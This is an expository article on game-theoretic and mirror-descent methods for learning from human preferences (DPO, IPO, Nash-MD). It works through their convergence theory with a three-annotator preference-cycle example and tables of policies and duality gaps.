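# Game-theoretic and mirror-descent algorithms for learning from human preferences, and how they converge

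## Preferences, games and mirror descent before 2023

Methods for learning from human preferences use people's comparisons between a language model's answers to train it to produce more of what people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Most developers turn many such comparisons into a score for each response and train the model to score highly. Since 2023, a second family of methods has not used a score. These methods treat each comparison as a round of a game between two models, each of which submits a response, and search for a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

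The algorithms for finding such a model come from convex optimisation, chiefly from mirror descent. Most of the theory about them concerns convergence: whether the sequence of models that training produces settles down, where it settles, and how long that takes. The answers depend on a few coefficients that the developer sets by hand. Nearly all of these ideas predate their use in learning from human preferences. Voting theorists had a version of the equilibrium by 1965, and by 2017 game theorists had shown why the simplest update rule tends to circle around it.

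### Scores and the KL penalty

A *policy*, π, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is a policy, and π(y) is the probability that it produces response y. The *reference policy*, μ, is the fixed model from which training starts, usually one already trained to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The formulas below hold for each prompt separately, so they omit the prompt.

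Standard training, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out before proposing a shortcut, begins with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a score r(y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. It is 1/2 when the two responses have equal scores, and 2/3 when y's score is higher by ln 2, about 0.69. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign the scores. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the other one.

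The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π, μ), with KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The first term is the expected score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy μ. The KL divergence is zero when π and μ agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that μ rarely produces. Developers want the penalty because the fitted score is reliable only near the responses used to fit it, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The regularisation coefficient τ is the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

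This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by τ, write r(y)/τ as log exp(r(y)/τ), and merge the logarithms. The result is

−KL(π, π_r) + log Z, with π_r(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z and Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is π_r, which is obtained by multiplying each probability under the reference policy μ by exp(r/τ) and rescaling. A score lead of δ multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(δ/τ). When τ is very large, the policy stays close to μ. As τ shrinks to zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response that μ can produce. The same algebra solves any problem of the form "expected payoff minus a multiple of KL", and it applies again later to mirror descent.

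Notation varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the KL penalty, while Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write τ for that weight and use β for the weight of the reference policy in a mixed opponent. Other authors write the step size as its reciprocal. From here on, τ is the weight of the KL penalty, β is the weight of the reference policy in a mixed opponent (0 is self-play, 1 is playing against the reference), and η is the step size, with a larger η meaning a longer step.

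### Three annotators and no score

Three annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

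No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this table, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to equal ln 2, but they always sum to zero.

A reward model will still return scores, but they depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Let the reference policy be (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) over A, B and C. If developers show annotators all three pairs equally often, symmetry makes the fitted scores equal, and the best policy is the reference itself for every τ. Suppose they instead draw both responses from the reference policy, as is common. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss to zero shows that each response's predicted win rate against the reference policy must match its actual win rate. The actual rates are 1/2 for A, 11/24 for B and 13/24 for C, which give scores of 0, −0.168 and +0.168. C now ranks first because it does well against A, which appears often in the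 data. The fitted model predicts that people prefer C to B 58% of the time, but they actually prefer B 67% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the best policy under these scores is about (0.27, 0.02, 0.71). As τ falls to zero, it becomes "always C", which loses to B two times in three. Munos and colleagues point out that, in general, a reward model depends on the policy that supplied its data, whereas a model of the pairwise probabilities, given enough data, does not.

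Cyclic majorities, known as Condorcet's paradox, seem to be rare in politics. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies that found the paradox possible but probably not widespread. It becomes more likely with more options. In simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model of opinion, one option beat all the others in 98% of cases with three options but in only 59% with fifty. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), whose typical application is choosing between rankings of search results, reports that problems without such a winner arise regularly in practice. A prompt has far more than fifty possible responses, but many are near-copies of one another, so I would not apply either figure to language models.

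Even without a preference cycle, a policy with a higher average score can lose most of its comparisons. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. One policy always gives a response with score 1, while another gives a response with score 20 a tenth of the time and one with score 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but loses about 66% of its comparisons with the first. This conflict arises only when the KL penalty or the limits of the network rule out always giving the top-scoring response, which is best by both measures.

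### The preference game and its equilibrium

The alternative is to use the pairwise probabilities directly. A *preference model* is any function that gives probabilities P(y ≻ y′) satisfying P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. For two policies, P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. In the *preference game*, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other chooses π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always sum to one, and the two roles are interchangeable.

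A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists here, since the highest win rate the first player can secure equals the lowest to which the second player can limit it. By symmetry, this win rate is 1/2. So there is always a policy, possibly a randomised one, that wins at least half the time against every other policy, even when preferences form cycles.

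In the example, response A beats a policy with probabilities (a, b, c) with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/6, B with probability 1/2 + (c − a)/6, and C with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/6. At an equilibrium, none of these can exceed 1/2, so b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b. All three are therefore equal, and the only equilibrium is the uniform policy, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

For policies that are not at equilibrium the usual yardstick is the *duality gap*, which Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define as

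max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

The gap of a policy π is the sum of what a best-responding opponent can gain against it in each of the two roles, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate against π, minus one. The reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a gap of 1/12, since C beats it with probability 13/24. The policy "Always C" has a gap of 1/3.

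The same object appears in voting theory. The payoff for each pair of candidates is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and these payoffs define a zero-sum game. Its equilibrium strategies are *maximal lotteries*: probability distributions over candidates that no candidate beats on expected margin. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace the idea to Kreweras, who proposed a version in 1965 that uses only the winner of each majority comparison, and to Fishburn, who gave the general form in 1984. Several other groups later rediscovered the majority version. The maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd, as with the three annotators. If one candidate beats every other, the lottery picks that candidate with certainty, so it randomises only when majorities cycle or tie.

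Brandl and colleagues also proved that this is the only rule, in a broad class of probabilistic rules, that meets two consistency conditions, which no deterministic rule can meet together. If two electorates would each accept a given lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too. If an option splits into near-copies, the other options must keep their probabilities, and the copies must divide the original's probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

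The condition on copies matters for text because any answer can be paraphrased in countless ways. If an exact duplicate of A is added to the example, A and its duplicate together get probability 1/3 at equilibrium, and B and C keep 1/3 each. A ranking by average win rate over everything on the list does change. The responses tie at 1/2 before the duplication, but afterwards C leads with 13/24 and B trails with 11/24, although nobody's preferences have changed. These are also the win rates against the reference policy, because duplicating A has the same effect as giving it half the weight. Whether immunity to copies and cycles makes the equilibrium a good target for training is a separate dispute.

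The move from voting to machine learning came with *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. Earlier work had mostly assumed that one action beats all others. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption and aimed for the equilibrium, which they called the *von Neumann winner*. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, so a payoff of zero is a win rate of one half. They extended the idea to policies, which are rules that choose an action after seeing some context, by treating each policy as a row in a very large table of duels. One of their algorithms finds the winner by running two copies of a standard learning procedure against each other, a method they call sparring, which resembles self-play training of language models. Sparring has good guarantees but needs time and memory in proportion to the number of policies. Two other algorithms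 reduce this to the logarithm of that number if the learner has access to a good classifier-training routine.

### Mirror descent, one step at a time

For three responses a linear program finds the equilibrium at once. No program can list every response a language model might give, so the practical methods improve a policy gradually, from samples. Mirror descent is the basic scheme. At step t the policy πₜ plays against itself, and the next policy maximises its payoff against πₜ minus a charge for moving away from πₜ:

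πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η Σ π(y) P(y ≻ πₜ) − KL(π, πₜ) ].

This is the earlier KL problem in new clothes. The win rate P(y ≻ πₜ) stands where the score stood, πₜ stands where μ stood, and the price of divergence is 1/η. The solution therefore has the same form:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Game theorists know this rule as *multiplicative weights*. Since the game is symmetric, both players can run it from the same start, and a single sequence of policies describes them both.

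We can work through one step by hand, starting from the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with a deliberately long step of η = 10. The win rates are 1/2, 11/24 and 13/24. Only the differences between them matter, so we can subtract 1/2 from each to get 0, −1/24 and +1/24. Multiplying by 10 and exponentiating gives factors of 1, 0.659 and 1.517. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives 0.5, 0.165 and 0.379, and dividing by their sum, 1.044, gives the new policy (0.48, 0.16, 0.36). Probability has moved from B to C, which was the right response to an opponent that plays A half the time.

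With further steps, the policy circles the equilibrium and ends up farther from it than it began. C has 70% of the probability after the third step. B, which is preferred to C, has 71% after the fifth, and A, which is preferred to B, has 83% after the ninth.

A shorter step would not cure this. Against any policy whatever, the uniform policy in this game wins exactly half the time, so the update never pulls towards it. Writing out the KL divergence from the uniform policy to πₜ shows that each step adds

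log Σ πₜ(y) exp(η (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)),

and this is positive whenever the win rates differ, because the exponential function is convex and the average of P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 under πₜ is zero. For small η the increase is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. Halving the step quarters the outward drift per step and leaves its direction alone. In the limit of infinitely short steps the drift vanishes, the divergence stays constant, and the policy orbits for ever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of this for continuous time. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, almost every trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, and the result covers a wide family of learning rules besides multiplicative weights.

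What does converge is the average. Take logarithms in the update rule, add up T steps from the reference policy, and use a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) to bound the rescaling terms. For every response y,

P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/μ(y))/(ηT) + η/8,

where π̄ is the average of the T policies. A longer step shrinks the middle term and swells the last. The best compromise is an η proportional to 1/√T, after which no response beats π̄ by more than √(log(1/μ(y))/(2T)). So the policies circle while their average closes in on equilibrium. This is *average-iterate convergence*. *Last-iterate convergence* is the stronger property that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player best-responds to the mixture of all the opponent's past strategies, likewise guarantees only the average.

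The difference hardly matters in a small game, where averaging three numbers is easy, but it is the main difficulty for language models. Playing π̄ means picking one of the T past models at random to generate each answer, which requires storing all of them. In the running example, with η = 0.04, it takes about 7,000 steps for the bound above to guarantee that no response beats the average more than 51% of the time. Storing 7,000 versions of a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes nearly 100 terabytes. The bound would require even more steps for long texts, because they have tiny probabilities under any model, which makes log(1/μ(y)) far larger than the example's maximum of 1.4. Averaging the models' parameters takes little compute, but it generally produces a different policy from averaging their outputs. Munos and colleagues give the memory and compute needed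 to store and sample from many past models as a main reason for wanting convergence in the last iterate.

Such methods already existed by then. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, studied an "optimistic" form of multiplicative weights, which replaces the current payoff with twice the current payoff minus the previous one. They proved that its final policies converge when the equilibrium is unique and η is a small enough constant. Their theorem doesn't specify how small η must be or give a convergence rate. Adding the KL penalty to the game itself is another way to stop the circling, and it was the first that researchers tried on language models.

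### Two shortcuts: DPO and IPO

While this theory sat in the game-theory literature, work on language models was simplifying the standard pipeline. Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the closed form can be read backwards. If π is the best policy for some score r, then

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z.

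The awkward constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of any difference between scores. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry loss gives *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which minimises the average of

−log σ( τ log(π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)) − τ log(π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)) ).

DPO uses no separate reward model and does not sample from the policy during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair incorrectly. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm.

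DPO replaces the two-stage procedure but has the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as best-fitting scores exist. On the three annotators, with pairs from the reference policy and τ = 0.1, DPO also ends at (0.27, 0.02, 0.71).

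The same paper found that τ can lose its effect. If every annotator prefers y to y′, Bradley–Terry can match a probability of one only with an infinite gap in scores. Dividing that gap by τ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never produces y′, whatever the value of τ. This can happen with little data even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time. The paper argues that two-stage training suffers less from this because reward models in practice underfit and never reach infinite scores, an accidental safeguard that DPO lacks.

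The proposed remedy, *identity preference optimisation* or IPO, replaces the score with the win rate against a fixed opponent. Let ν be that opponent, normally the policy that generated the data. (The paper calls it μ and writes π_ref for the reference.) IPO maximises

P(π ≻ ν) − τ KL(π, μ),

and by the usual algebra the solution is proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ). A win rate cannot exceed one, so τ always keeps its grip. With two responses, one of them always preferred, and with μ and ν both uniform, IPO gives the better response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)): 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% at any τ. In practice IPO trains on recorded pairs by regression, pushing

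log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(μ(y⁺)/μ(y⁻))

towards the target 1/(2τ) and penalising the squared error. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on toy problems. With three responses and one recorded comparison per pair, all in a consistent order, DPO converged on the top response for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. They trained no language models, so these experiments illustrate the algebra and say little about practice.

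The running example shows what IPO fixes and what it leaves alone. Here the opponent is the reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Reward model or DPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.148 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.107 |
| Any of the three, τ near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

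With the same τ = 0.1, IPO stays much closer to the reference policy than DPO does. This is mostly because the two methods use different units. Near even odds, a Bradley–Terry score changes about four times as fast as a win rate, so a τ chosen for one method means little in the other. The more important result, in the last column, is that both methods leave the policy easier to beat than it was before training, and lowering τ eventually makes it easier still. Both methods learn to favour C, which does well against the reference policy but loses to B. Cai and colleagues therefore class IPO as optimisation against a fixed policy, with no guarantee against stronger opponents, rather than as a game-theoretic method proper.

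It is very close to them, though. The IPO row of the table matches the mirror-descent step worked out above to the last digit, because maximising the win rate against μ with a KL penalty of weight τ is one step of mirror descent from μ with η = 1/τ. Repeating the step with each new policy as the opponent turns IPO into self-play, and it then circles as self-play does.

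## Nash-MD and the regularised preference game (December 2023)

Repeated IPO steps circle because nothing in the preference game pulls a policy towards the equilibrium. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind added such a pull in an approach they called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which later papers mostly shorten to NLHF. Like standard training, it has two stages. Developers first train a neural network as the preference model. They can start with a language model that already compares answers when prompted, and fine-tune it on human comparisons. They then search for an equilibrium of the game that this preference model defines. When the policy changes, developers can keep training the same preference model on new comparisons, whereas they would have to refit a reward model to the new policy's responses.

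Two parts of the paper matter for convergence: a modified game, and an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose final policy provably approaches that game's equilibrium.

### A penalty for both players

In the *regularised preference game*, the payoff of π against π′ is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy μ and increased by the other player's penalty. The two payoffs still add up to one, and the roles are still interchangeable, so any policy scores 1/2 against itself. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because preference models, like reward models, are most reliable near their training data, and because developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. The penalty also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

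Suppose the opponent plays the equilibrium policy π\*. The first player then maximises P(π ≻ π\*) − τ KL(π, μ), because the opponent's penalty does not depend on π. This is the familiar problem of an expected payoff minus a multiple of KL, so the best response is μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ), rescaled. At equilibrium π\* must be its own best response, which gives

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z.

This is the IPO formula with the policy itself, rather than a fixed opponent, in the exponent. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive the same equation and identify its solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced in 1995 for players who favour better options without always choosing the best one.

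A short calculation shows why there cannot be two solutions. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The constants cancel, because both sets of probabilities add up to one, and this remains:

KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁) = (1/τ) [P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂)].

The first and last terms in the bracket are 1/2 each, and the two middle terms add up to one, so the right-hand side is zero. A KL divergence is never negative, so both divergences must be zero and the policies must be equal. The uniqueness proof by Munos and colleagues uses the same cancellation and also covers equilibria in which the two players might use different policies.

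The original game lacks this property. When an exact duplicate of response A joins the three annotators' list, A and its copy together receive probability 1/3 at equilibrium, but any split of that third between them is an equilibrium. In the regularised game, the two copies have the same win rate, so their probabilities must be in the same ratio as under μ. If μ divides A's old probability between the copies and is otherwise unchanged, B and C keep their equilibrium probabilities, so the regularised game retains this form of immunity to duplicates.

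The equation has π\* on both sides and no closed-form solution. One could insert a guess for π\* on the right, compute the left, and repeat with the result as the next guess. If the first guess is μ, the first result is the IPO policy. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the guesses spiral towards the solution, but once they are close, the error shrinks by only about 8% per round. With τ = 0.01 they spiral away from it, so a usable algorithm has to take shorter steps.

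### What the penalty costs

The equilibrium π\* scores at least 1/2 in the regularised game against every policy π′. Writing out the payoff and rearranging gives a limit on how badly it can do in the original game:

P(π′ ≻ π\*) ≤ 1/2 + τ [KL(π′, μ) − KL(π\*, μ)].

So no opponent that stays as close to μ as π\* does can beat π\* more than half the time, and μ itself loses to π\* unless the two are identical. An opponent farther from μ can win more than half the time, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times its KL divergence from μ. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, call a win rate of at least 50% against every competitor "robust alignment", and they object to the regularised game because its equilibrium does not guarantee this.

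In the running example, with μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the size of the loss depends on τ as follows. The last column gives the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent.

| Policy | A | B | C | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 45.8% |
| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 1 | 0.498 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 45.7% |
| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 46.8% |
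| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.346 | 49.7% |
| Original equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% |

At τ = 0.1, the duality gap in the original game is 0.063. IPO with the same τ had a gap of 0.107, worse than the reference policy's 0.083, so replacing the fixed opponent with the policy itself helps here. At τ = 0.01, the gap is almost zero.

In the row for τ = 1, the policy beats the reference policy μ, as the inequality requires, but is slightly easier to exploit than μ. When the penalty is heavy, the equilibrium is in effect one small step away from μ, and that step reduces the probability of B because B does badly against μ. But B is the response that beats C, so reducing it leaves the policy more exposed to an opponent that always plays C. In this example, the regularised equilibrium is easier to exploit than μ whenever τ is above about 0.21.

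The inequality is loose even here. "Always C" has a KL divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39 from μ, so at τ = 0.1 the inequality caps its win rate at 63.6%, but its actual win rate is 53.2%. Substituting the fixed-point equation into P(π′ ≻ π\*) shows that adding the term −τ KL(π′, π\*) to the upper bound turns the inequality into an equality.

For text, the simple version of the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Take a response of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to which μ gives an average probability of one half per token. An opponent that always produces this response has a KL divergence of 200 × log 2 ≈ 139 from μ. With τ = 0.1, the bound on its win rate is above 14, although a win rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 51% would require a τ of about 0.00007. Zhou and colleagues face the same difficulty with a uniform reference policy over N responses. They set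 τ = ε/(4 log N) to bring the original game's duality gap down to ε, and log N grows in proportion to the length of the text. These are worst-case figures, and the true loss may be far smaller, as it is in the example, but it can't be determined from τ alone.

Liu and colleagues built a three-response game to demonstrate the bias. People prefer the second response to the first 90% of the time, the third to the second 90% of the time, and the first to the third 80% of the time. The only equilibrium chooses the three responses with probabilities (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), mirror descent on the original game moved away from this equilibrium, while an algorithm for the regularised game converged to a different point.

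Because of this bias, a reported "duality gap" means little unless one knows which game it refers to. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the original gap from a regularised one, which uses P_τ instead of P. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by half the regularised gap. In the running example at τ = 0.1, an algorithm that solved the regularised game exactly would have a regularised gap of zero but an original gap of 0.063.

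### The Nash-MD update

Each step of Nash-MD has two parts. The first builds a *geometric mixture* of the current policy and the reference policy:

ρₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The weight on μ, the mixture coefficient β, is here the product ητ of step size and penalty. A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities. A response that is very rare under either policy therefore tends to stay rare, unlike in an ordinary mixture, where one would sometimes answer with one model and sometimes with the other.

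The second part is a mirror-descent step that starts from this mixture and also plays against it:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ρₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ρₜ)).

In the running example with τ = 0.1 and η = 5, ητ = 1/2, so the mixture is the square root of the product of the current policy's and μ's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the current policy is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), which leans heavily on C, the square roots of 0.2 × 0.5, 0.1 × 0.25 and 0.7 × 0.25 are 0.316, 0.158 and 0.418, and rescaling gives the mixture (0.35, 0.18, 0.47). Against this mixture, the win rates of A, B and C differ from one half by −0.049, +0.019 and +0.030. Multiplying these differences by 5, exponentiating, multiplying by the mixture's probabilities and rescaling gives the new policy, (0.27, 0.19, 0.53). The KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the policy falls from 0.26 to 0.07, mostly because of the pull towards μ.

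Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs from this in one place only. Its step follows the gradient of the regularised payoff, and the gradient of the penalty contributes −τ log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)). Collecting the logarithms of πₜ and μ produces the same geometric mixture as a starting point. Munos and colleagues show that the update is therefore

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ρₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

Both methods penalise moving away from ρₜ equally, but ordinary mirror descent plays against the current policy, while Nash-MD plays against the mixture. From (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the ordinary step leads to (0.22, 0.27, 0.51). It raises the probability of B much more than the Nash-MD step does, because B does very well against the current policy, which plays C 70% of the time, but only slightly better than average against the mixture, which plays C less often.

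Neither method needs to store any policy besides the current one and the reference.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem of Munos and colleagues concerns the *tabular* case, in which every response has its own adjustable probability and the algorithm knows every win rate exactly. It bounds the KL divergence from π\* to the current policy after each step:

KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*, πₜ) + 2η².

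The proof follows the two parts of the update. Building the mixture changes the distance according to

KL(π\*, ρₜ) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*, πₜ) + ητ [KL(π\*, μ) − KL(ρₜ, μ)],

and the mirror-descent step from ρₜ against ρₜ then gives

KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π\*, ρₜ) + η [1/2 − P(π\* ≻ ρₜ)] + 2η².

When the two lines are added, the bracketed terms combine into η [1/2 − P_τ(π\* ≻ ρₜ)]. This cannot be positive, since π\* scores at least 1/2 against every policy in the regularised game, so it can be dropped. This step depends on the choice of opponent, because the first line produces a penalty term for ρₜ, which completes the regularised payoff only if ρₜ is also π\*'s opponent.

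Of the two remaining terms, the factor 1 − ητ reflects the penalty's pull towards equilibrium, and 2η² accounts for the outward drift of self-play. Halving the step size η halves the pull but quarters the drift, so for any τ above zero, the pull exceeds the drift if the step is small enough, except very close to the equilibrium.

If η stays constant, applying the inequality T times gives

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π\*, π₀) + 2η/τ.

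The first term falls exponentially, but the second is a floor that more training does not lower. The floor is real and not merely a weakness of the proof, and the update rule shows where it comes from. Where Nash-MD with a constant step comes to rest, the policy satisfies π ∝ μ exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ), with the mixture ρ in place of π as the opponent. Raising this to the power 1 − ητ and multiplying by μ^(ητ) gives

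ρ ∝ μ exp((1 − ητ) P(y ≻ ρ)/τ).

This is the fixed-point equation of the regularised game with a larger coefficient, τ/(1 − ητ). The *opponent* therefore reaches the equilibrium of a more heavily penalised game, and the policy is the best response to that opponent. With τ = 0.1 and η = 5, the opponent converges to the equilibrium for τ = 0.2, and the policy converges to (0.43, 0.19, 0.38) instead of (0.42, 0.23, 0.35). Ordinary mirror descent does not have this bias, because if it converges, it converges to π\* for any step size.

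In this example the floor, 2η/τ, is 100, but the policy ends at a KL divergence of only 0.005 from π\*. Part of the gap comes from the constant in the bound. Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the bound for averaged policies, allows η²/8 in place of 2η², which divides the floor by 16. The rest arises because the theorem has to hold for every preference model and any number of responses.

To remove the floor, the step must shrink as training goes on. Munos and colleagues choose η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, counting from zero, and prove by induction that

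KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

With this schedule the weight on μ in the mixture is ητ = 2/(t+2), which does not depend on τ. The weight is 1 at the first step, then 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, and about 2% after a hundred steps. At the first step the opponent is the reference policy itself and η is 1/τ, which makes the step identical to IPO with coefficient τ. The starting policy has no influence on the result, so the bound does not contain the initial distance. The opponent then moves gradually towards the current policy, so the algorithm starts as IPO and approaches self-play. The penalty coefficient still determines the policy the algorithm converges to and the step sizes. Munos and colleagues kept the mixture weight fixed when they trained language models, and left a decaying weight to future work.

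In the running example with τ = 0.1, the KL divergence from π\* is 0.026 at the reference policy, 0.018 after the first step of this schedule and 0.013 after the second. The theorem's bound is 800/(T+1), which takes about 30,500 steps to fall below the starting value of 0.026. The bound is useful for text because it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which is very large, or on the smallest probability under μ, which is very small.

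### "Linear" or "O(1/T)"

Later papers disagree about how fast Nash-MD converges. Chen and colleagues write that it converges linearly in the regularised game, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Tiapkin and colleagues call the rate polynomial, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call it sublinear. Zhou and colleagues list both rates in a table of algorithms.

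The labels describe different step sizes. With a constant step the error shrinks linearly until it reaches the floor, while with the shrinking step it goes to zero, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/T. Zhou and colleagues saw the constant-step pattern in simulations that used exact win rates, the same step size for every method, and a fixed mixture weight of 0.125 for Nash-MD. Nash-MD's regularised duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then levelled off at a higher value than their own method's.

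The constant step and the shrinking schedule need similar numbers of steps to reach a given accuracy. To guarantee an error of ε with a constant step, one can set η = ετ/4, which puts the error floor at ε/2. Reducing the rest of the error to ε/2 then takes about (4/(ετ²)) log(2K/ε) steps, where K is the initial error. The shrinking schedule needs about 8/(ετ²). Apart from the logarithm, both counts grow as 1/ε. Calling the constant-step result "linear" therefore overstates it, because linear convergence to π\* would need a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ε).

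Ordinary mirror descent turned out to have exactly that. Munos and colleagues knew of a last-iterate guarantee for it, but the speed in that result depended on the smallest probability under μ, and they presented their own bound's freedom from this quantity as an advantage of the new opponent. Liu and colleagues, relying on existing results about games of this kind, showed that the ordinary update satisfies

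KL(π\*, πₜ) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^t KL(π\*, μ), for any η up to τ/(τ² + 1/2),

when training starts from μ. There is no floor, and the smallest probability does not appear. The result had a precedent older than Nash-MD. Wang and colleagues restate a theorem of Sokota and colleagues from 2022 on "magnetic" mirror descent, which is the same update with the step size rescaled, and it too gives a linear rate for small steps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* is a more recent addition: *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a linear last-iterate rate for mirror descent with a step size fitted to the preferences. Playing against the mixture is therefore not necessary for the final policy to converge, and extragradient methods later reached linear rates by another route.

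With τ = 0.1, Liu and colleagues' theorem allows a step size of at most η ≈ 0.196, and at that step size the guaranteed error falls by about 1% per step. After 1,000 steps it is about 1/19,000 of its initial value, while the Nash-MD bound is still 0.8. These figures compare only the guarantees. On the running example with η = 5, well outside the theorem's range, both methods converge within about twenty steps.

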